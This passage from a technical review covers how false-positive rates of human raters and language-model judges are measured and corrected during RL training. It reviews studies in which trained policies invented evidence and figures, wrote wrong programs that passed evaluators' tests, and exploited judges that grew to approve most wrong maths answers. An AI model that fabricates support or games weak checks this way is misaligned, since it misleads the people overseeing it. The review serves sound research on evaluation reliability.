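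The difference in FPR is hard to calculate prompt by prompt, because the two checkpoints fail on different prompts and many prompts have no pair of wrong outputs to subtract. Resampling by prompt avoids this problem. The team draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as in the original set. For each prompt drawn, it takes all the labelled outputs from both checkpoints, with their weights. It then computes both FPRs and their difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval for the difference in FPR. Pairing helps little if the checkpoints rarely fail on the same prompts, and it doesn't remove the composition effect.

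Drawing whole prompts also accounts for similarity between outputs to the same prompt. Suppose a team has eight wrong outputs for each of 45 prompts, and the evaluator approves either all or none of a prompt's outputs. The 360 outputs provide only as much information as 45. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the standard error a third of its correct size. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

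Adding prompts therefore usually helps more than adding outputs per prompt. When prompts are scarce, repeated sampling still helps. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference in average score from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Bowyer and colleagues found that with few questions, intervals were too narrow whether they came from resampling or from standard errors that allow for groups. A team can check its own procedure by sampling the same checkpoint twice and comparing the two samples as if they came from different checkpoints. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of such comparisons should appear significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind and also resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

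Testing many checkpoints produces false alerts even if every interval is correct. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Comparing all 20 checkpoints with the same baseline makes the test results correlated, which lowers this figure somewhat. A team that reports only the most alarming checkpoint will still often report noise.

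evalci corrects for all the comparisons made, including those a user might prefer to leave out. Under its Holm procedure, the smallest of 20 p-values must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Its alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is more lenient and limits the expected share of alerts that are false.

Both procedures need the full set of p-values, which a team doesn't have while training is running. The team can instead plan 20 checks in advance and require p < 0.0025 at each. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at one checkpoint then takes about 670 wrong outputs instead of 353. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses "anytime-valid" tests, which keep their error guarantee however often someone looks at the results.

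### Correcting the approval rate

Labelling every checkpoint is expensive, so teams look for ways to get more from the approval rates they already log. The oldest method is a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the identity approval rate = FPR + J × accuracy, solved for accuracy:

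accuracy = (approval rate − FPR) ÷ J

If an evaluator has an FPR of 0.3 and approves correct outputs at a rate of 0.9, Youden's J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An overall approval rate of 0.60 implies that the model's accuracy is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.6 = 0.50. The team can also infer the share of approvals that went to incorrect outputs.

Dividing by J is necessary because an imperfect evaluator shrinks differences in accuracy. With a J of 0.6, a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the approval rate by only 6 points. The division restores the difference, but it also enlarges every error in the approval rate and the FPR. With a J of 0.1, a 2-point error in the approval rate becomes a 20-point error in the accuracy estimate. If J is 0, the approval rate contains no information about accuracy.

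*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives an interval that includes the uncertainty in all three inputs. It also shows that, at 50% accuracy and with equal error rates on right and wrong outputs, the correction is better than calculating accuracy from the labels alone only if J exceeds about 0.71, even with unlimited unlabelled outputs. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, none of the seven judges tested was good enough for the correction to have an advantage. With weaker judges, Rogan–Gladen saves labels only if the team reuses the same calibration for several models or checkpoints.

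Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts with accuracy in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to whether that sample contains unusually many approvals. Its tuned version, PPI++, is:

accuracy = labelled accuracy + λ × (approval rate on unlabelled outputs − approval rate on labelled outputs)

The weight λ minimises the variance of the estimate, and is about 0.625 for the evaluator above when there are many unlabelled outputs. Suppose that 52% of 200 labelled outputs are correct, and that the evaluator approves 64% of the labelled outputs but 60% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample probably has a slightly higher share of correct outputs than the full set, so the estimate falls to 0.52 + 0.625 × (0.60 − 0.64) = 49.5%.

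With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points using the labels alone, 4.6 with Rogan–Gladen and 2.8 with PPI++. As J approaches zero, λ does too, so PPI++ relies on the labels and avoids Rogan–Gladen's division by a near-zero J.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap with weak judges. In simulations with a J of 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the data labelled, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, the widest of which covered almost the entire range of possible values.

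Chen and colleagues also prove that, for right-or-wrong labels, the best-tuned PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to estimating accuracy separately among approvals and rejections, then weighting each estimate by how common its group is. This is the scaling-back calculation from the stratified example, where 75% of 600 approvals and 12.5% of 400 rejections are correct, giving an accuracy of 50%. A team that labels both groups at each checkpoint therefore gets an efficient estimate of accuracy from the same labels it uses to estimate the FPR.

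No correction can make a judge better at telling good responses from bad ones. *Who Drifted* fitted corrections for a cheap judge on 600 items and tested them on the next 600. The corrections removed almost all of the judge's upward bias on every criterion. On verbosity, however, the cheap judge's scores carried almost no information about the stronger reference judge's scores, so the corrected score was little more than an average.

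### Why an early calibration goes stale

Rogan–Gladen is attractive for training runs because a team can label outputs only at the first checkpoint, but this works only if training doesn't change the FPR. The team measures the FPR and the approval rate on correct outputs at that checkpoint, then uses both numbers to correct every later approval rate.

Suppose the stored FPR is 0.3 and the stored true-positive rate is 0.9, and the FPR then rises to 0.6 while accuracy stays at 50%. As in the first worked example, the approval rate climbs from 60% to 75%. Using the stored values, the estimated accuracy is (0.75 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 75%.

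| Invented run | First checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Accuracy, corrected with the stored calibration | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% | none |

The correction makes the comparison worse. The apparent gain is 15 points in the uncorrected approval rate and 25 after dividing by the stored J. Collecting more outputs only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate.

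Fiedler derives the general formula for this bias. If only the FPR has changed, the error in estimated accuracy is the share of wrong outputs times the rise in the FPR, divided by the stored J. Here that is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.25. A fall in the approval rate on correct outputs causes an error in the opposite direction, equal to accuracy times the fall, divided by J. The same mismatch therefore causes three times as much error when J is 0.2 as when it is 0.6. Fiedler shows that any estimator that recovers a difference in accuracy from approval rates and a shared calibration must have this factor of 1/J.

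In Fiedler's simulations, two models differed in accuracy by 5 points, and the judge had a J of 0.3 for one of them. As its J for the other model rose, the shared correction became steadily more biased. By the time the two J values differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained comparatively stable.

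The failure was worse on real data. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from responses to questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and had two judges assess the remaining reasoning. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The shared correction used labels from Qwen's answers for both models, as a team might reuse labels from an early checkpoint for a later one.

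| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, biology (true difference: +4.8 points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Uncorrected difference | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
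| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With shared calibration, both judges scored the better model far below the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Separate calibrations removed this false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly favored the better model but overstated the difference. With twice as many labels, it still estimated differences of 14.2 and 13.3 points, with intervals that excluded the true difference.

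The reversal came mainly from a difference in how often Mistral Large approved correct answers. It approved only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's, and by Fiedler's formula this accounts for nearly all of the bias. The FPR differed only slightly, at 65% for Gemma 3 and 60% for Qwen. A team that tracks only the FPR could therefore miss the change that makes its correction inaccurate.

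Lee and colleagues state that reusing old labels is valid only if the evaluator's approval rates for correct outputs and for wrong outputs each stay the same, though accuracy can change. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when accuracy was 50% in the test data and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the calibration data, whereas basic prediction-powered inference did not. Reusing old labels is no safer with PPI++. In the invented run, first-checkpoint labels and a λ of 0.625 would give an accuracy of about 59% at the later checkpoint, whether the true figure was still 50% or had risen to 75%.

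For a training run, reuse is thus defensible if the policy makes the same kinds of mistakes less often and the evaluator treats its correct outputs as before. An evaluator whose errors are random meets the condition automatically. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in response length, style or prompt type can violate it, and training often changes length and style. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the corrected results, but this helps only with features that are measured.

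A judge can stay calibrated during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge that estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The developers calibrated the judge on other data and compared its probabilities with an answer key on all 25,600 outputs from each run. The gap between average reward and true accuracy stayed flat, and the reward never exceeded the accuracy. This check relied on a label for every output, and the result covers one small policy on tasks with an answer key.

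Fiedler advises reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using one calibration for both models, but an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both accuracy gaps excluded zero.

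A more direct check is to label a few outputs from the later checkpoint and compare their accuracy with the corrected figure. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a similar test, which checks whether a stored calibration's errors average zero on the new policy's outputs. In the invented run, 50 fresh labels would give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 7 points, precise enough to detect an error of 25 points. Reliably detecting an error of 10 points would take about 200 labels. With that many, the team could estimate the later checkpoint's accuracy directly with PPI++ and would have little reason to reuse the old calibration.

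## Measuring human evaluators before and after RLHF

Human verdicts are slow to collect, and the best-known measurement of people's false-positive rates covers only two points in training, before and after RLHF. Wen and colleagues, who presented this work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, found that people approved far more of a policy's wrong outputs after training than before. A critique in the ICLR 2026 blog track attributes much of the effect to faults in how the researchers trained the policies.

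### The tasks and the people who judged them

In the reading task, the policy received a question about a QuALITY passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. It chose one and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program for an APPS problem, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests.

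Wen and colleagues started with two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They fine-tuned each on examples of good answers, then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). For reading, they used two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and the general one on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena.

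No large set of human verdicts existed for the programs, so the programming reward had to imitate human judgment in another way. In a pilot, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Correctness, measured by the full test suite, correlated with evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

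Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged answers in the reading task, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task. After ten practice items, they dropped those who were careless, cheated, or always accepted the policy's arguments. The false-positive rates therefore describe screened evaluators, and less selective hiring would probably give higher rates.

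Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A rating of 50% ("not sure") therefore counted as a rejection.

The pay discouraged answering "not sure". A programmer who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could expect $5 for a verdict with 100% confidence, $3 for one with 75%, and $2 for "not sure", so some approvals will have been guesses, both before and after training. Wen and colleagues set the payments this way on purpose and warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities.

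Each comparison used 250 questions. On 200, the two policies were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers, and on the other 50 only one was right. Approval, accuracy and error rates are calculated from all 250, reweighted to match the policies' usual outputs. The false-positive rates are calculated only from the questions that both policies got wrong, about 100 per comparison, which removes the composition effect.

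### How much the false-positive rate rose

| Training reward | FPR before | FPR after | Change in FPR | Change in approval rate | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

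The policies' accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, so the higher approval rates did not come from better work.

With about 100 wrong outputs per policy and one verdict on each, the 95% intervals for the three rises are roughly 11 to 38, 10 to 37, and 5 to 32 points. All three exclude zero, but they are too wide to give a precise estimate of the effect's size. The two reading rows start from the same initial policy, but its FPR is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. Each row has its own set of questions that both policies got wrong, and a gap of that size between two such samples is not unusual.

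The approval and error rates provide a check on the change in FPR that doesn't depend on the both-wrong questions. Approving a wrong output raises both rates, while approving a correct one raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If half of the outputs are correct, the sum of the changes in the two rates equals the change in FPR over all wrong outputs, and the change in the approval rate minus the change in the error rate equals the change in the approval rate on correct outputs. The policies answered about half of the reading questions correctly. With the task-specific reward, FPR rose by about 22 points and the approval rate on correct answers fell by about 10. With the general reward, FPR rose by about 17 points and the approval rate on correct answers rose by about 2.

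On the same assumption, the evaluators' J fell from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward and from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one. Each value is uncertain by at least 0.12 either way. A negative J means that people approved wrong answers more often than right ones, which is worse than chance. But the evaluators had little accuracy to lose, because even before RLHF, with three minutes to read a long passage, they did only slightly better than chance.

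Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two policies to test whether a few gullible evaluators could have produced the rise. The rate was higher after RLHF for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is the weakest because it comes from ten people.

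Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained policy. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both policies. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

Wen and colleagues also trained control policies with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the FPR increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. PPO alone therefore doesn't explain the main result, which also depends on the reward.

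The control is harder to interpret for the reading task. Training on the right answer did not improve the policy's arguments, which were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "not sure". Those verdicts counted as rejections and kept the FPR down, even though the evaluators hadn't found the error. In programming, by contrast, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

### What the convincing errors looked like

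On the reading task, the policies invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and in one case some of it supported the other answer. One argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After RLHF, arguments defended one answer throughout, and their logical gaps were harder to see. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated figures for the gains to national economies. The evaluator accepted the answer and cited the figures as a reason.

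In programming, the initial policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full APPS test suite and the initial policy's program passed 58.3%, but only the initial policy's program failed the evaluator's own tests.

The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to read. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual input. One initial program, for a problem about giving change at a cinema, checked the two previous customers' banknotes without making sure there had been two. An evaluator spotted this easily. The trained policy's program had no such obvious bug, so the evaluator wrote five tests, and the program passed them all.

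The reward depended on two simple tests chosen to resemble those people write, so it encouraged something close to passing an evaluator's own simple tests. However, the evaluators' tests were new to the policy, and it never received feedback from the evaluators it misled. An error learned from an automatic reward can therefore mislead people too.

The study measured the false-positive rate only at the start and end of training, so the 24-point increase might have happened in the first tenth of training or built up steadily, and the rate might have peaked before the end. Stopping early would help in only some of these cases.

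### The faults in the training pipeline

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the study and first reran its reading experiment with the released code. They reproduced the training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each gave a single letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The released starting policy already answered B 88.5% of the time.

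The cause was in the code, which cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of their average length, before showing them to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that about 86–88% did not. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered 92–95% of questions correctly when it had the full passage, and the conclusion would hold even if it were wrong fairly often. A policy that lacks the information to answer a question can still earn more reward by arguing better for a guess.

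The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but not the story, so they could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot. The task-specific reward model had learned from the same inputs. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

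The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have favoured dense programs, which are harder to read. That could explain some of the tangled code, but the reward more directly explains why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests.

To see what difference the faults made, Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process such long inputs, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the policy reason before answering, and wrote new prompts that told the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (Their appendix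 describes the rise as 36% to 70%; either way it is large.)

Because this run changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues did another that kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that didn't see the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove the pattern, and they didn't test which. Each run needed eight A100 GPUs for about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

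They did not repeat the human study, rerun the programming task or correct the run that used the task-specific reward. The missing human study matters most for a false-positive rate, because people's false-positive rate can rise even without reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while true accuracy falls. In the corrected run, 28% of the final policy's answers were still wrong. Nobody has checked whether people would approve a larger or smaller share of these than of the initial policy's wrong answers.

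### The reply

The version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from the original authors. They say that popular training libraries, including trlx, which they used, commonly truncate inputs. They accept that the largest AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts but think that many other companies cannot.

They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to simulate weak supervision, because people with little time can't check every argument against a long document. Earlier experiments on AI debate had also used judges who couldn't read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

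The dispute over intention concerns the paper's main claim to novelty. Wen and colleagues had contrasted their work with experiments that induce deception on purpose, and said that they studied misleading behaviour arising from standard practice. In their reply, they describe the reward's flaws as part of the design but maintain that the deception was unintended, because they never prompted the policy to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded it for misleading people. They add that intention is a matter of degree and that people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

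The reply is persuasive about intention in the narrow sense that a hackable reward isn't an instruction to deceive, but it is less persuasive about realism. Llama 2 accepts 4,096 tokens, so the code discarded far more of each story than it had to. The reward model was supposed to share the human evaluators' errors, but it simulated them poorly because it had less information than they did. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes to search it.

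### Which claims survive

The measurements of human error are still valid because the faults affected how the policies learned but not how people judged the outputs. Evaluators didn't know which policy had written an output, and the reference labels predated both policies. The 35 screened readers did approve 65% or 70% of a policy's wrong answers, whatever made those answers so persuasive.

The reading task does not support the original inference about ordinary RLHF. A developer who found that most training questions were unanswerable would normally fix the data, and the one corrected run produced a much more accurate policy. The control run shows that a perfect reward misleads people less than an imperfect one, but it can't support the inference either, because it doesn't separate the effect of ordinary flaws in human preferences from the effect of a reward model that never saw the story.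 The 24-point rises are best treated as what can happen when a policy can improve its arguments but not its answers.

That situation arises with faulty code, but also when a task is beyond the policy's ability or when raters lack the means to check an answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has happened in production systems trained on users' reactions. They question how much the incentive affects ordinary training on paid annotators' judgments.

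The programming result is somewhat better supported. Most problem descriptions were complete, and in the LessWrong version the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. But the result comes from ten evaluators, has a p-value of 0.049, and involves a model trained with a reward based on two easy tests, which few developers would use today.

### Evidence from grade-school maths

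In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the initial policy and from checkpoints at 3,000 and 7,000 steps.

At the start of training, the contractors could reliably tell right from wrong solutions. They became slower and less accurate on the trained policy's solutions, especially for questions that the policy couldn't reliably solve. The policy had begun solving each question several ways within one response, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues report the contractors' overall accuracy but not their false-positive rate, so some of the extra errors may be rejections of correct solutions that the contractors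 couldn't follow.

This differs from the control run trained on true correctness, where the human FPR increased relatively little. The time limits may account for part of the difference, since 45 seconds is too short to work through a long solution. The contractors also judged the whole solution, whereas readers in the QuALITY task only had to decide which answer was right. Even an exact reward doesn't guarantee that outputs stay easy for people to judge, because a reward based only on the final answer doesn't constrain the style of the solution.

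Kirchner and colleagues also trained policies to produce checkable solutions. In each round, they trained a small verifier model to recognise correct solutions, then rewarded a "helpful" policy for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" policy for wrong solutions that convinced it. Contractors judged the helpful policy's solutions more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the initial policy's, and many more of them were correct, though fewer than when a policy was trained on correctness alone.

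Contractors' accuracy on the sneaky policy's solutions fell from round to round. Nearly all of these solutions were wrong by design, so the fall means a rising FPR. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how human FPR changes over training, but the developers deliberately rewarded this policy for convincing errors. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that this part was a flawed pilot. Contractors saw the rounds in training order, so fatigue or practice could also have changed their accuracy.

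Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the before-and-after FPR measurement with people judging a policy from a corrected RLHF pipeline. The size and timing of the rise under ordinary preference training are therefore unknown.

### What a study with more checkpoints would take

The 150 hours reported for the original study can help estimate how much time a longer one would need. At three minutes per verdict, 250 verdicts on one policy in a reading setting take 12.5 hours. Evaluators spent roughly nine minutes on each program, so 250 verdicts on one programming policy take about 38 hours. Evaluating two policies in each of the three settings takes 126 hours, and the control runs bring the total to a little under 160. Because this total is so close to the reported 150 hours, most outputs probably received only one verdict.

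Each further checkpoint in all three settings would therefore add about 63 hours. Four checkpoints would take about 250 hours and could show whether a rise came early or late, if the rise is large. Ten would take about 630 hours, and evaluators' pay at the original rates would be at most $37,500, excluding recruitment and training costs.

Using existing benchmarks such as QuALITY and APPS saves evaluators' time, which is the scarce resource. These benchmarks already have reference labels or tests, so a team can identify the wrong outputs first and then choose which ones evaluators see. The team should still include correct outputs, because evaluators who notice that nearly everything is wrong will start rejecting by default. Correct outputs are also needed to calculate J.

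| Rise to detect, with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs | Verdicts per checkpoint | Reading, hours per checkpoint | Programming, hours per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 180 | 9 | 27 |
| 30% to 40% | 706 | 35 | 108 |

These figures use the sample sizes that give 80% power for a single comparison. Ten checkpoints with the larger sample would take about 350 hours for reading and 1,080 hours for programming. A team that expects a rise as large as the one in the original study can use the smaller sample, but would then often miss a rise of 10 points.

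Nobody should judge the same question twice, so evaluating ten checkpoints requires at least ten programmers. With ten, each would spend about 38 hours judging 250 questions, and fatigue could easily affect the later verdicts. Twenty programmers would halve each person's load. Half of the original programming recruits failed the screening, so the team might have to hire 40 to keep 20.

Labelling a few checkpoints first and filling in the gaps later saves time, but it means the checkpoints can't all be judged in one mixed batch. If a second wave of judging happens weeks after the first, it should repeat outputs from the first and last checkpoints, using evaluators who haven't seen those questions. A difference between the two waves' judgments of the same outputs then shows that the evaluators have changed.

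The team should also report "not sure" verdicts separately from rejections. If a policy's wrong answers move evaluators from rejection to doubt, the policy has become more persuasive, but its FPR under the original threshold stays the same. Paying evaluators to report their confidence honestly, for example with a quadratic scoring rule, would make the "not sure" verdicts more informative.

Finally, a control policy trained on true correctness and measured at the same steps would show how much of any rise in the false-positive rate comes from the preference reward. Adding this control would roughly double the judging time, though the shared starting point would need judging only once. For the reading task alone, with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model, four checkpoints of each policy would mean seven sets of outputs. At 250 verdicts per set, judging would take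 about 88 hours, well under the original study's total. Training would require additional GPU time.

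## Measuring language-model judges and rubric graders during training

Language-model judges are fast enough to test at many points in a training run, so researchers have been able to see when the judges' false-positive rates rise and by how much. The clearest measurements over time come from maths problems, where an answer key provides the reference labels.

### Judges of maths answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward was the score of a frozen judge that read the problem and the solution but not the answer key. Before training, Wang set an approval threshold for each pairing so that the judge passed 80% of correct answers, then kept that threshold fixed to measure the FPR. The table covers the smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters. The J values are calculated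 from the FPRs and the threshold.

| Judge | FPR before training | FPR, steps 101–150 | J before training | Highest possible J, steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 0.37 | 0.01 | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 0.35 | 0.01 | 33% to 9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 0.35 | 0.09 | 33% to 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 0.54 | 0.14 | 33% to 25% |
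| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.11 | 33% to 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 0.52 | 0.24 | 33% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.53 | 33% to 33% |

At a fixed threshold, a change in calibration may explain part of the rise in FPR, as with Iyengar's reward models. But a judge can't approve more than 100% of correct answers, so J can't exceed 1 minus the FPR. The 3B Qwen judge's J therefore fell from 0.54 to at most 0.14, which means it got worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The 7B Qwen judge's J might still have been 0.53, so a general rise in scores could explain much of the increase in its FPR.

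Most of the judges failed early. The 3B Qwen judge's FPR passed 49% at about step 17 and 63% at about step 26. The 7B Qwen judge was much slower to fail and less predictable. In one of its four runs with the small policy, its FPR reached 58% at step 119. The other three runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and the FPR never stayed that high.

One of the approved errors was a simple addition mistake. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, had to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly found the individual counts of 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

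No pairing of judge and policy raised average held-out maths accuracy by more than 4 points. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points and the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore did not cause the smaller policy's failure to improve, but they probably caused its accuracy to collapse to 9% or 2%, since it held steady under the answer key.

In Zhou's experiments, the policy and the judge began as the same model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote four terse answers to each GSM8K question and judged them without the answer key. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%, so by the end nearly four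 in five approvals were wrong. The FPR rose from 65% to 91%. The approval rate on correct answers stayed at about 96%, so the fall in J from 0.31 to 0.06 came entirely from the judge approving more wrong answers.

When a model trains on its own verdicts, its FPR may rise because it has become a more lenient judge. Zhou tested this on 128 questions by keeping the original model as the judge. Its FPR still rose from 65% to 89%, because the answers had become harder to reject. They had also become shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the increase. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy barely changed.

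The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. Gemma-3-12B's FPR rose from 76% to 92% and Qwen3-14B's from 57% to 77%. Llama-3.1-8B's FPR rose less, from 48% to 57%, but its approval rate on correct answers fell from 75% to 65%. Its J therefore dropped from 0.27 to 0.08, which means it ended up distinguishing correct from incorrect answers almost as poorly as the other two.

Combining the judges helped little. A strict ensemble, which approves an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all do, still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs. In one run it accepted 55% and Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges rejected few of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. Using the ensemble as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three approved from 41% to 73%. It also raised the FPR of Qwen3-14B, which was not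 in the ensemble, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to approve a plausible answer, any voting rule that counts approvals in an answer's favour will tend to accept the most plausible wrong answers. Adding judges helps only if some of them can detect errors in another way.

Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. The FPR rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. A flat FPR in a single training run may therefore be due to a lucky seed.

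### Making the judge answer first

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to change what the judge writes before its verdict. One prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still approved 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers on the 128 questions. Another prompt made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and approval required the two to match. With that prompt the FPR was 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

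The order matters because a language model generates each token from the text before it. A judge that scores first bases its score on the problem and a finished, fluent solution, and its later explanation can't change that score. A judge that writes "41" before scoring can compare it with the policy's "31".

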